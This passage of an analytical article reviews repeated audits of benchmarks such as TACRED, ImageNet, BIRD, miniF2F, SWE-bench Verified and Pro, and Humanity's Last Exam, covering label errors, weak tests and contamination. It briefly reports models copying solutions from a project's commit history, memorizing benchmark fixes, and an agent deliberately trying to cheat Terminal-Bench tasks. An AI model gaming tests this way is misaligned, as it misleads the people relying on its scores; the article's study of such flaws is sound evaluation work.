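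Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of version 2.4, but people still report individual errors. *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* (2024) describes a conversation in which the user accepts a suggestion to visit All Saints Church, but the label omits the church's name. The rule for version 2.4 is to record the name if the user asks for more information about the church, so this may be another dispute about the rule.

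Researchers also continue to use different versions. *Diable* (2023) says that the variety of versions and clean-up procedures makes fair comparison difficult, and tests its own system on 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4. In October 2026, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* used version 2.4, while *TPBench* used 2.2. *TPBench* looks for places where a user's request changes, and has to discard changes that only respell the same value, which is in effect its own clean-up of the older labels.

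### TACRED

TACRED contains about 106,000 sentences, mostly from news and web text. Each sentence has two marked phrases and is labeled with the relation between them, such as employee and employer, or with "no relation". Crowd workers labeled the sentences for the first release in 2017. Models are scored by F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations that the model finds.

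Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, asked trained annotators to check the 5,000 sentences in the development and test sets that were hardest for models. More than half needed a new label. With the corrected test labels, the average F1 score of a large group of models rose from 62.1 to 70.1. Because the audit targeted hard sentences, its error rate is weak evidence of the error rate in the other 101,000, which kept their original labels.

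In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Póczos (2021) then had crowd workers relabel the whole TACRED dataset, including the training data, and concluded that 23.9% of the original labels were wrong. They also redefined relations that annotators had found ambiguous and dropped sentences without a reliable label. The new version has about 91,000 sentences and 40 relation labels, down from 42. The 23.9% therefore includes both labels that were wrong all along and labels that became wrong under the new definitions. It doesn't measure errors in the new labels.

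The three versions give very different scores. In *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, Zhou and Chen report that one model design scored 74.6 on TACRED, 83.2 on TACRED Revisited and 91.1 on Re-TACRED. Only the development and test labels differ between the first two, so the gain of 8.6 points comes from the correction. The further gain of 7.9 points doesn't show how many errors Alt and colleagues had missed, because Re-TACRED also has cleaner training data, different relations and fewer doubtful sentences.

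### ImageNet

ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and asked people to confirm that the pictures showed that class. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it could therefore be labeled "desk" or "computer", depending on which search found it.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, collected the classes that a range of models proposed for each image and asked people which were present. An image could now have several correct labels. The team left out 3,163 of the 50,000 validation images because they had no labels left, leaving 46,837. On the new labels, recent models had improved less than their original scores suggested. Some models' predictions agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so the original labels had become a poor way to compare the best models.

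The new scoring accepts any of several labels, so its scores can't be compared directly with ordinary ImageNet scores. Much of the relabelling also reflects a change in the labelling rule. For example, the label "desk" was correct under the old rule for a photograph that also shows a computer, but it is incomplete under the new one.

In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that a few of the best models still made. They used a different set of labels, which another team had made for part of the validation set and which allowed more than one label per image. Those models scored about 97% on these labels. Nearly half of the answers marked wrong turned out to be acceptable, and the reviewers added the missing labels. The review therefore found faulty labels on roughly 1.5% of the images for any one model. The reviewers did not check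 images where the models' answers matched the labels, so they would have missed any errors that models and labels shared.

In the most recent comparison, Guo found that for 14% of the images, the 2020 labels and a newer relabelling disagree on whether the original label is correct. Repeated review can leave few visible faults in one set of labels, as it did for those Vasudevan and colleagues checked. But two careful teams that start from scratch with different procedures still reach different answers on many images, so ImageNet has not converged on a single set of labels.

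### BIRD

BIRD tests whether a model can turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Each task has a question, a database, a reference query and often a hint that explains a term. The grader runs both queries and passes the model if the results match. Annotators worked double-blind, and experts reviewed their work. Researchers mostly use the development set of 1,534 tasks because the answers to the test set are secret.

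SQL experts at Arcwise checked 498 tasks in an official subset, Mini-Dev, and reported faults in 161 (32.3%). In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked the same tasks with the help of an AI tool and counted 263 with faults (52.8%), including all 161 from the earlier audit. Both audits used the first version of Mini-Dev, so the increase of 102 reflects only differences in what the auditors noticed and chose to count.

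Some of the additional faults are clear errors that the first audit missed. Several reference queries about schools also include school districts, because the annotators had marked the column that separates the two as not useful. In questions about Formula One, annotators assumed that drivers with the status "+1 Lap" had not finished, although these drivers finished one lap behind the leader. Once Jin and colleagues had found a misunderstanding of the data like these, they looked for it in other tasks on the same database.

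Other faults count as errors only under some standards. Some hints define a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. Jin and colleagues count this as an error because the result can be a year too high, but a model that follows the hint will match the reference. They also count ambiguous questions, which occur in 78 of the 263 faulty tasks. Published error rates for BIRD range from about 7% to 53%, and *SALUS* attributes the spread to differences in method and definition.

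In November 2025 the maintainers released a corrected development set, which five PhD students and a group of industry engineers had reviewed using a year of user reports. The *SALUS* team compared it with an earlier copy and found that the reference query had changed in 475 tasks. In 109 of these, the question and hint were the same but the new query returned a different result. The team confirmed that all 109 old queries had been wrong.

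A random sample gives a better estimate of how many faulty tasks the maintainers' update left. Two PhD students independently reviewed 200 random tasks from the earlier copy, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found 68 faulty tasks, or 34% (95% confidence interval about 27% to 41%). The update had changed 21 of these and left the other 47 unchanged, or about 69% (interval roughly 57% to 79%). If the sample is typical, the full set contains about 360 such unchanged faulty tasks.

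Changing a task does not necessarily fix it, either. When the team judged the same 200 tasks again in the new version, it found 69 faulty ones, one more than before. If the update had fixed all 21 tasks and damaged none, the error rate in the sample would have dropped from 34% to 23.5%. The paper does not state the new number of faulty tasks, but it can be worked out from the results for the paper's automatic detector, which caught 86% of the faulty tasks, wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones and had an F1 score of 0.8429. The only whole numbers that fit these figures are 59 faulty tasks caught, 10 missed and 12 false alarms, since 2 × 59/(2 × 59 + 10 + 12) = 0.8429.

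Of these 69 tasks, 47 were already faulty and the update left them unchanged. The other 22 must be tasks that it changed without fixing or that the reviewers had judged sound in the earlier copy. The update changed only 21 of the previously faulty tasks, so the reviewers must have judged at least one of the 22 sound before. The update may have introduced an error into that task, or the reviewers may have judged it differently the second time. The earlier copy also differed from the original release in 103 tasks, so some of the versions judged sound may never have been in an official release.

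*SALUS* estimates that 39% of tasks in the whole development set were faulty before the update (33% to 45%) and 37% afterwards (30% to 43%). The estimates combine the output of its detector, which looks for disagreement between AI-written queries and the reference, with the detector's error rates on the sample. The intervals overlap heavily, so the true rate may not have fallen. This is the clearest evidence against convergence in any of the five histories, because the same team applied the same procedure to the same tasks before and after a repair.

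Errors on this scale can change which method looks best. Jin and colleagues took a separate random sample of 100 development tasks and corrected 48 of them. They rewrote the query in 41 tasks and the question in 19, and in six they added data to the database so that wrong queries would no longer return the right result by chance. They ran 16 openly available methods on both versions. Twelve scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh.

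CHESS gained partly because many of its original answers were already correct. On 12 tasks where only the reference query changed, it went from fail to pass, and on 11 of those its original query already matched the corrected reference. Another method, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two tasks because it had counted duplicate entries, the same mistake the annotators had made.

With a sample of only 100 tasks, a score of 62% has a margin of error of nearly ten points. But chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain most of the changes in ranking after correction. The ranking on the uncorrected sample was close to the ranking on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 means the same order), but its correlation with the ranking on the corrected sample was only 0.32.

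The ranking of methods also depends on which parts of a task are corrected. When only the queries in these 100 tasks were corrected and faulty questions and hints were left in place, the ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking after the full repair. Jin and colleagues released both kinds of correction for Mini-Dev as separate datasets. A BIRD score can therefore refer to the original tasks, the November 2025 update or one of several outside corrections, and these versions can rank the same methods differently.

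### miniF2F

miniF2F contains 488 mathematics problems at the level of school olympiads, half for validation and half for testing. People translated each problem into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof line by line. The model has to write a proof, and Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking, accepts or rejects it. The benchmark needs no answer key for this, but someone still has to translate the problem correctly.

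*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces how the dataset split into many versions. The first release used Lean 3. The 2023 project *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* issued its own version, and Kaiyu Yang converted the problems to Lean 4 and later corrected some of them. The developers of the Kimina-Prover model published another version of the test half. The company Harmonic released its own corrected set of 485 problems, and another repository distributes the same statements but divides them differently into validation and test problems.

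The most thorough revision is miniF2F-v2, by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025). They manually compared the formal statements with the original wording and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. They released corrected statements and proofs.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues then ran automatic checks on seven versions of miniF2F and on versions of four other benchmarks. Some findings are only warnings. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so the checks flag any subtraction or division they can't confirm is safe. Other findings come with a proof that the statement is defective.

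| Version of miniF2F | Problems | All findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| Yang, later version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| Kimina-Prover, test half | 244 | 37 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F-v2, "complete" | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| miniF2F-v2, "statement" | 488 | 181 | 8 |

The total number of findings is a poor guide to quality. In Yang's version, it rose from 79 to 135 while the number of proven defects fell from 13 to 6 and statements with a known counterexample fell from 5 to 0. For defects that a machine can prove, this version did converge. The fully revised miniF2F-v2 still has eight proven defects in each form, including three counterexamples. The counts don't show whether these defects predate the revision or were introduced by it.

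A version with no proven defects can still have bad translations. One problem defines a new operation, a \* b = a^b + b^a, and requires a proof that 2 \* 6 = 100. Harmonic's version drops the definition and requires only a proof that 2^6 + 6^2 = 100, while two older versions keep it. However, Harmonic's version includes both parts of a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which is to prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal, while several older versions omit the second part.

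#### What a proof checker can find

Lean can confirm that a statement is false if someone supplies a counterexample or a proof of its negation. Failed proof attempts alone don't show that the statement is false, because a very hard problem can produce the same failures as an impossible one.

Lean can also help expose contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. In an early version of a problem in CombiBench, another benchmark in the audit, *N* was meant to be the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal statement assumed that no number below *N* is a period. But Lean's definition counts zero as a period of every sequence, so the assumption could never hold, and a model could prove the theorem without solving the problem. The kernel accepts such a proof because the logic is valid. A separate check for contradictions, or a person who reads the proof, can find the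 fault.

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, not against the problem's original wording, so it will accept a proof of a statement that is true but easier than the original problem. Finding a missing equality case or definition therefore requires a person or a language model to compare the two texts. The kernel would also accept a faithful translation of a problem that was wrong in the first place.

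In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the software around the kernel could make a proof attempt appear successful although the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least one of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed miniF2F solutions to this bug. Correcting the problem statements would not have prevented this error.

#### Scores without a version

Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't say which version of miniF2F they used. The versions differ in ways that both raise and lower scores. A false statement counts as a failure for every model, while an oversimplified one can give a model credit for an easier problem. In a small test, the team corrected 20 defective statements from four datasets. Of two models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two.

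Problems with the same name can even state different theorems, so a model that proves one has not proved the other. An older version of one 1962 olympiad problem assumes that √(3 − *x*) − √(*x* + 1) is greater than 1/2 and requires proving the upper bound 1 − √31/8 on *x*. Harmonic's version takes the square root of the whole difference before comparing it with 1/2, and the bound becomes 1 − √127/32.

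On a test set of 244 problems, each problem is worth about 0.4 percentage points, so differences in five or six problems between versions can produce a two-point gap between equally good models. If a paper names the exact version it used, others can rerun a model on that version or check the saved proofs against corrected statements. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model, an easier translation or fewer impossible problems.

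## Repeat audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks grade answers with software tests, so most audits examine the tests rather than an answer key. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 items. OpenAI published a screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and the data company Scale AI released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in 2025. Developers had checked the items in Verified and Pro, but later audits found serious faults in both.

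### How developers screened SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench items. Before starting, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how much the problem description left out, and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the item should be removed. The developers could also report any other major problem in a free-text field.

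OpenAI removed an item if any of its three reviewers gave it a severe rating. It chose this rule because reviewers easily overlook faults, and accepted that the rule would also discard some sound items. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the items, which left about 540. OpenAI then selected 500 of these, including as many as it could of the items that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

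GPT-4o's best score with openly available agent software rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

An early outside estimate of the error rate in SWE-bench Verified was reassuringly low, at 5% to 10%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 items that none of the five leading systems had solved. They found 14 with an unclear description or an overly strict test. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be faulty, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to items that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. The estimate covers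 only faults that make correct solutions fail. Brand and Denain mention that the tests might also pass code with new bugs, but they did not count such cases.

UTBoost looked for those cases. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for each item, then ran them on the developers' fix and on the patches coding agents had submitted. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified items. For those 26 items, 584 agent patches had passed the original tests, and 92 of them were wrong.

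The faulty log reader, which misread test names that ran over several lines, had caused errors in the recorded test lists of 271 Verified items. In one Django item, it had recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Most of these errors didn't change the outcome, but correcting them showed that 79 patches had been wrongly marked as passing. With both repairs, 169 patches went from pass to fail and 11 of 45 systems changed rank. The leading system's score dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the system that had been second.

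UTBoost can find a weak test only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes it. At the time, agents had submitted passing patches for 81.6% of the Verified items. The method couldn't examine the rest, so the 26 items it found with weak tests are a minimum.

The later SWE-ABS study avoided this problem by having a language model write wrong patches on purpose. The model first adds tests for lines of code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then makes small changes to the developers' fix and keeps the versions that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each of these versions is correct. If a wrong version passes the enlarged test set, the system adds a test to catch it, and if a correct version fails, the system loosens the test responsible.

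Yu and colleagues obtained stronger tests for 50.2% of the Verified items in this way. The 30 leading agents had 11,041 passing patches, of which 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues attributed 46% of the wrong patches to faulty logic and 29% to incomplete fixes, which repair the main case but miss related code.

A programmer can strengthen almost any set of tests, so the 50.2% is not an error rate in the same sense as UTBoost's 26 items. The two studies also count differently, since the SWE-ABS paper credits UTBoost with strengthening only 10 items. Language models wrote the new tests and cast the votes, so some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject. Still, the result would have to be several times too high for weak tests to be a minor problem in Verified.

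### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem and selected the 138 it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

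| Fault | Share of the 138 audited problems | Number of problems | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check features the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

Because this was a targeted audit, the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems. If the engineers judged correctly, at least 82 of Verified's 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. For 59% of the whole set to be faulty, 215 of the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently would also have to be faulty. Few of those 362 are likely to have tests that reject every reasonable solution, but they could well have weak tests, which an audit of a model's failures is poorly suited to find.

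Even 16% is well above Brand and Denain's range. The choice of problems doesn't explain the gap, since at Brand and Denain's rate of 14 in 40, about 48 of the 138 problems would have been faulty, and OpenAI found 82. Brand and Denain also say they judged strictly to get an upper limit. OpenAI's larger teams must have noticed faults that Brand and Denain would have missed, or counted as faults things they would have accepted.

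OpenAI uses the pylint item whose tests import `get_annotation` as its example of tests that require specific implementation details. In an item from sympy, the tests cover features that the description doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* such that *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the description, it misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developers fixed this in the same change as two other reported problems, and the change also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The model sees only one of the three reports, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly but fail on the other two.

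### Models that have already seen the fix

Most people who solve the pylint problem would have no reason to name a function `get_annotation`, so the test rejects most correct solutions. A model that has memorized the developers' fix from its training data can reproduce the name and pass. All the SWE-bench projects are public, along with their fixes, release notes and discussions. Unfair tests make contamination worse, because on those items knowing the original fix matters more than programming skill.

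OpenAI noticed signs of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django problem, require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2, then implemented it. On a benchmark of 500 problems, 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memorization may not explain all 31, since a model can sometimes guess a name from the style of the surrounding code.

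To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models on every Verified problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated the answers, and in the most serious cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the details itself. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after receiving a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the code that a fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's ID.

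These examples show that all three models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. A model that can recite a fix when pressed also doesn't necessarily rely on it when working normally. Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes the benchmark invalid, pointing out that models scored about 0% at first and so had not memorised the answers. This is good evidence about the early models, which had also trained on public code, but it doesn't settle the question for models trained years later, after the benchmark had become famous. It is still unknown how many points contamination adds to a Verified score.

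### What three reviewers missed

Under the 2024 rule, a problem stayed in the benchmark only if all three reviewers rated both its description and its tests as having minor flaws at most. So three developers had reviewed each of the 82 faulty problems and found nothing seriously wrong. They may have made independent mistakes or all missed the same kinds of flaw, or the engineers in 2026 may have applied a stricter standard. OpenAI doesn't compare the two sets of labels, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed.

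The poor quality of the source material partly explains the remaining errors. The screening removed about 1,160 of the 1,699 items. Reviewers caught at most 93% of the faulty items, a figure that assumes every removed item was faulty and that the 82 were the only faulty items they missed. Yet about one in six of the surviving items was faulty, because so few sound items were left alongside the missed ones. If only a tenth of the original items had been faulty, reviewers with the same catch rate would have left an error rate below 1%.

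Spotting an overly strict test is also hard, because the reviewer has to imagine correct solutions other than the developers' own. The 2024 reviewers had time to learn about each project but were not necessarily experts in it, and that year's models produced few good solutions to compare. In 2026 OpenAI had 64 attempts at each problem by a much stronger model. When a reasonable solution fails on an import error, it is obvious that the test is too strict.

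Reviewers missed other faults because their instructions hardly covered them. The two questions they rated were both about whether correct solutions might fail. A reviewer who noticed that the tests would accept a wrong solution could say so only in the free-text field. The log reader was part of the grading software, not of any item, so reading items would not have exposed its errors. More reviewers with the same instructions would probably have caught more overly strict tests, but few of the faults that UTBoost found.

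Some items also failed to run properly on other people's computers. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 items out of its evaluations, typically because a test needs network access or the project's version is incompatible with the software it depends on. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 items, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. SWE-bench's developers have since fixed many of these problems, but older scores labelled "Verified" are based on slightly different sets of items.

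### A successor with more detailed instructions

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. Deng and colleagues wanted harder tasks, less contamination and fairer tests. They excluded small edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups, and they kept another 858 tasks secret so that they could later check whether models had become tuned to the public ones.

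To prevent false rejections, people added a list of requirements to each problem description and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. In the pylint case, the additions would have included `get_annotation`. When Deng and colleagues removed the additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. But the additions also explain the task better, so some of the drop may come from models building the wrong thing.

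Human reviewers then dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. Engineers ran the reference solution several times to find tests with unstable results. These steps and the Verified screening mostly guard against unfair failures, and neither checks whether an incomplete solution could pass.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and began recommending SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random Pro problems. Overly lenient tests were among the most common faults. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB requires letting invited users register without an email address, but both tests supply one. The auditor suspects that the collection process accepted any code change that touched a test file, even if the developers had only adjusted old tests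 to fit the new code.

The post also describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, an operator called "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of". The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix. They check whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expect the answer "false", so a correct solution fails.

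In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 64.7% of a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks, although the best agent scored 33 points lower on Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Harder tasks evidently don't come with better tests. The rates of strengthened tests for Pro and Verified are not strictly comparable, because the Pro sample included only tasks that some agent had already passed.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports an audit of Pro by the company Datacurve, which ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. Datacurve has an interest in this result because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. The sample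 of 30 tasks is also small, even with repeated runs.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited all 731 tasks, starting with an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

Two reviews of the flagged tasks ran in parallel. In the first, AI agents inspected the project's files, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. This helped them tell whether a careful programmer could infer a missing detail from nearby code. After several passes, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before looking at the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark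 was broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

These percentages, unlike the 59.4% for Verified, are shares of the whole public set. They are still minimums, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those were broken, that would add about 22 tasks, or three percentage points. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have shown roughly how many broken tasks the filter missed.

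The filter probably missed weak tests most often, because it relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and weak tests let faulty solutions pass. The reviewers also disagreed most about this fault. Engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. The SWE-ABS result suggests that both figures are too low, even allowing for its looser definition.

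OpenAI also reports that the two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases on what kind of fault a task had. Engineers often gave a task several labels, which makes some overlap more likely, so this figure indicates only moderate agreement about causes. The reviews agreed more closely on whether tasks were broken. None of the tasks the agents had judged broken was most often labelled sound by the engineers.

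Some models evidently pass tests that the engineers considered unfair. The engineers found about 180 tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, not counting roughly 69 whose main fault was weak tests. A model that failed all 180 and solved everything else would score 75%. The top model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of the 180. Datacurve's error rates are also hard to reconcile with that score, since a model whose solutions were all correct would score only 76% if the tests rejected 24% of them.

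Models may pass some tasks labelled "broken" because those tasks are still possible, and a model can guess what a test requires. Models may also copy the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models took the solution from the project's commit history, the record of changes to its code. Models may also have seen solutions in their training data, though in February OpenAI had found contamination to be rarer and milder in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

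### Interests and replies

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and its models had scored poorly on Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI published its audit on 8 July, the same week it released a new model.

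Scale AI has commercial interests of its own. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, had taken a 49% stake in Scale, and that OpenAI, a Scale customer, was ending its work with the company.

OpenAI's interest is a stronger reason to be careful about the audit's timing and choice of benchmark than to doubt its finding. Others had reported the same kinds of fault before July, and OpenAI had to withdraw its own advice from five months earlier. In a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had audited the whole public set estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's engineers found about 25%, excluding tasks with weak tests. The reader described the method only briefly, so the match is suggestive at best.

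Neither Scale AI nor SWE-bench's creators seem to have published a detailed reply to either audit. The commenter reported the faults in Pro's public code repository and got no answer. Scale had made some repairs before the audit. According to the update notes in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* repository, on 9 February it removed outdated tests, such as some that required the year to be 2025, and others it had never meant to include. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes the human checks and lists scores on the public tasks but doesn't mention OpenAI's findings.

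The official SWE-bench page still states that reviewers found Verified's task descriptions clear and its tests correct. Epoch AI, which in 2025 estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

The LessWrong audit of Pro used the method of an earlier audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had been checked more intensively than Verified. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. To find tests that accept wrong solutions, the benchmark's creators also had an AI agent try to cheat on every task.

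The benchmark still had weak tests. For the blog post *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. Claude gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The blogger reviewed these, judged two to be false alarms and felt unqualified to judge three, which left ten confirmed cases, or 11% of the benchmark. The blogger was then a fellow at Fulcrum, which makes an auditing tool, but published the ratings and notes so that others could check them.

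The lowest-rated task asks the model to find changes to a website that someone has lost in git and merge them into the main version. Finished copies of the files are in a folder the model can access, and the tests compare only the files' contents, so a model could pass by copying the files without recovering anything. In another task, the reference solution violates the instructions by accepting some internet addresses with extra zeros, and no test covers such addresses.

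The benchmark's creators could not have run this audit because Claude Opus 4.5 was not yet available when they did their checks. The audit also had a narrow aim. The Terminal-Bench team later repaired some tasks because outside software had changed, or because the tasks allowed too little time or computing power, but those tasks could still have had good tests. An auditor who only reads the files would probably miss such faults, which tend to appear when someone runs the task.

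## Repeat audits of questions written by experts

Some benchmarks collect very hard questions from specialists and mark each response against a short reference answer. Auditing one means working out the answers again, which few people can do for the hardest questions. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are well-known examples. Other specialists reviewed the questions in both before release, but later audits still led to changes in roughly a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

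### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 public questions. Mathematics accounts for 41% of them, biology and medicine for 11%, physics for 9% and chemistry for 7%. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered \$5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and \$500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

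*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describes the full selection process. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading AI models. A question went on to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for a multiple-choice question, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard. Like other filters that keep the questions models fail, this one raised the share of questions with errors as well as the share of difficult ones. If 3% of the attempted questions had wrong answers, the share among those that passed the filter could have been as high as 16%.

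Two rounds of expert review followed. The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, they gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help contributors write questions with a single definite answer that a computer could mark. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best of about 6,000 remaining candidates. They published 2,500 and kept a private set to check whether models had become tuned to the public one.

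Each submission included a detailed solution, so a reviewer could follow the contributor's reasoning without solving the question independently. This is much faster, but it makes it easier to accept the contributor's mistakes. After release, the organisers held a public review period in which anyone could report a problem. Such reports can lead to corrections, but they don't give an error rate.

### Why audits of the exam disagree

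In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers estimated 18%, and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising as people report faults.

The gap between 29% and 18% is larger than FutureHouse's margin of error, so the two checks probably also used different definitions of a fault. An answer that conflicts with published research isn't always wrong. The organisers accepted questions based on unpublished research and rejected those that a quick search could answer, so some correct answers may contradict older papers or have no support in print. Conversely, an answer can be wrong because of a calculation error that no paper has discussed. FutureHouse's figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share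 of wrong answers.

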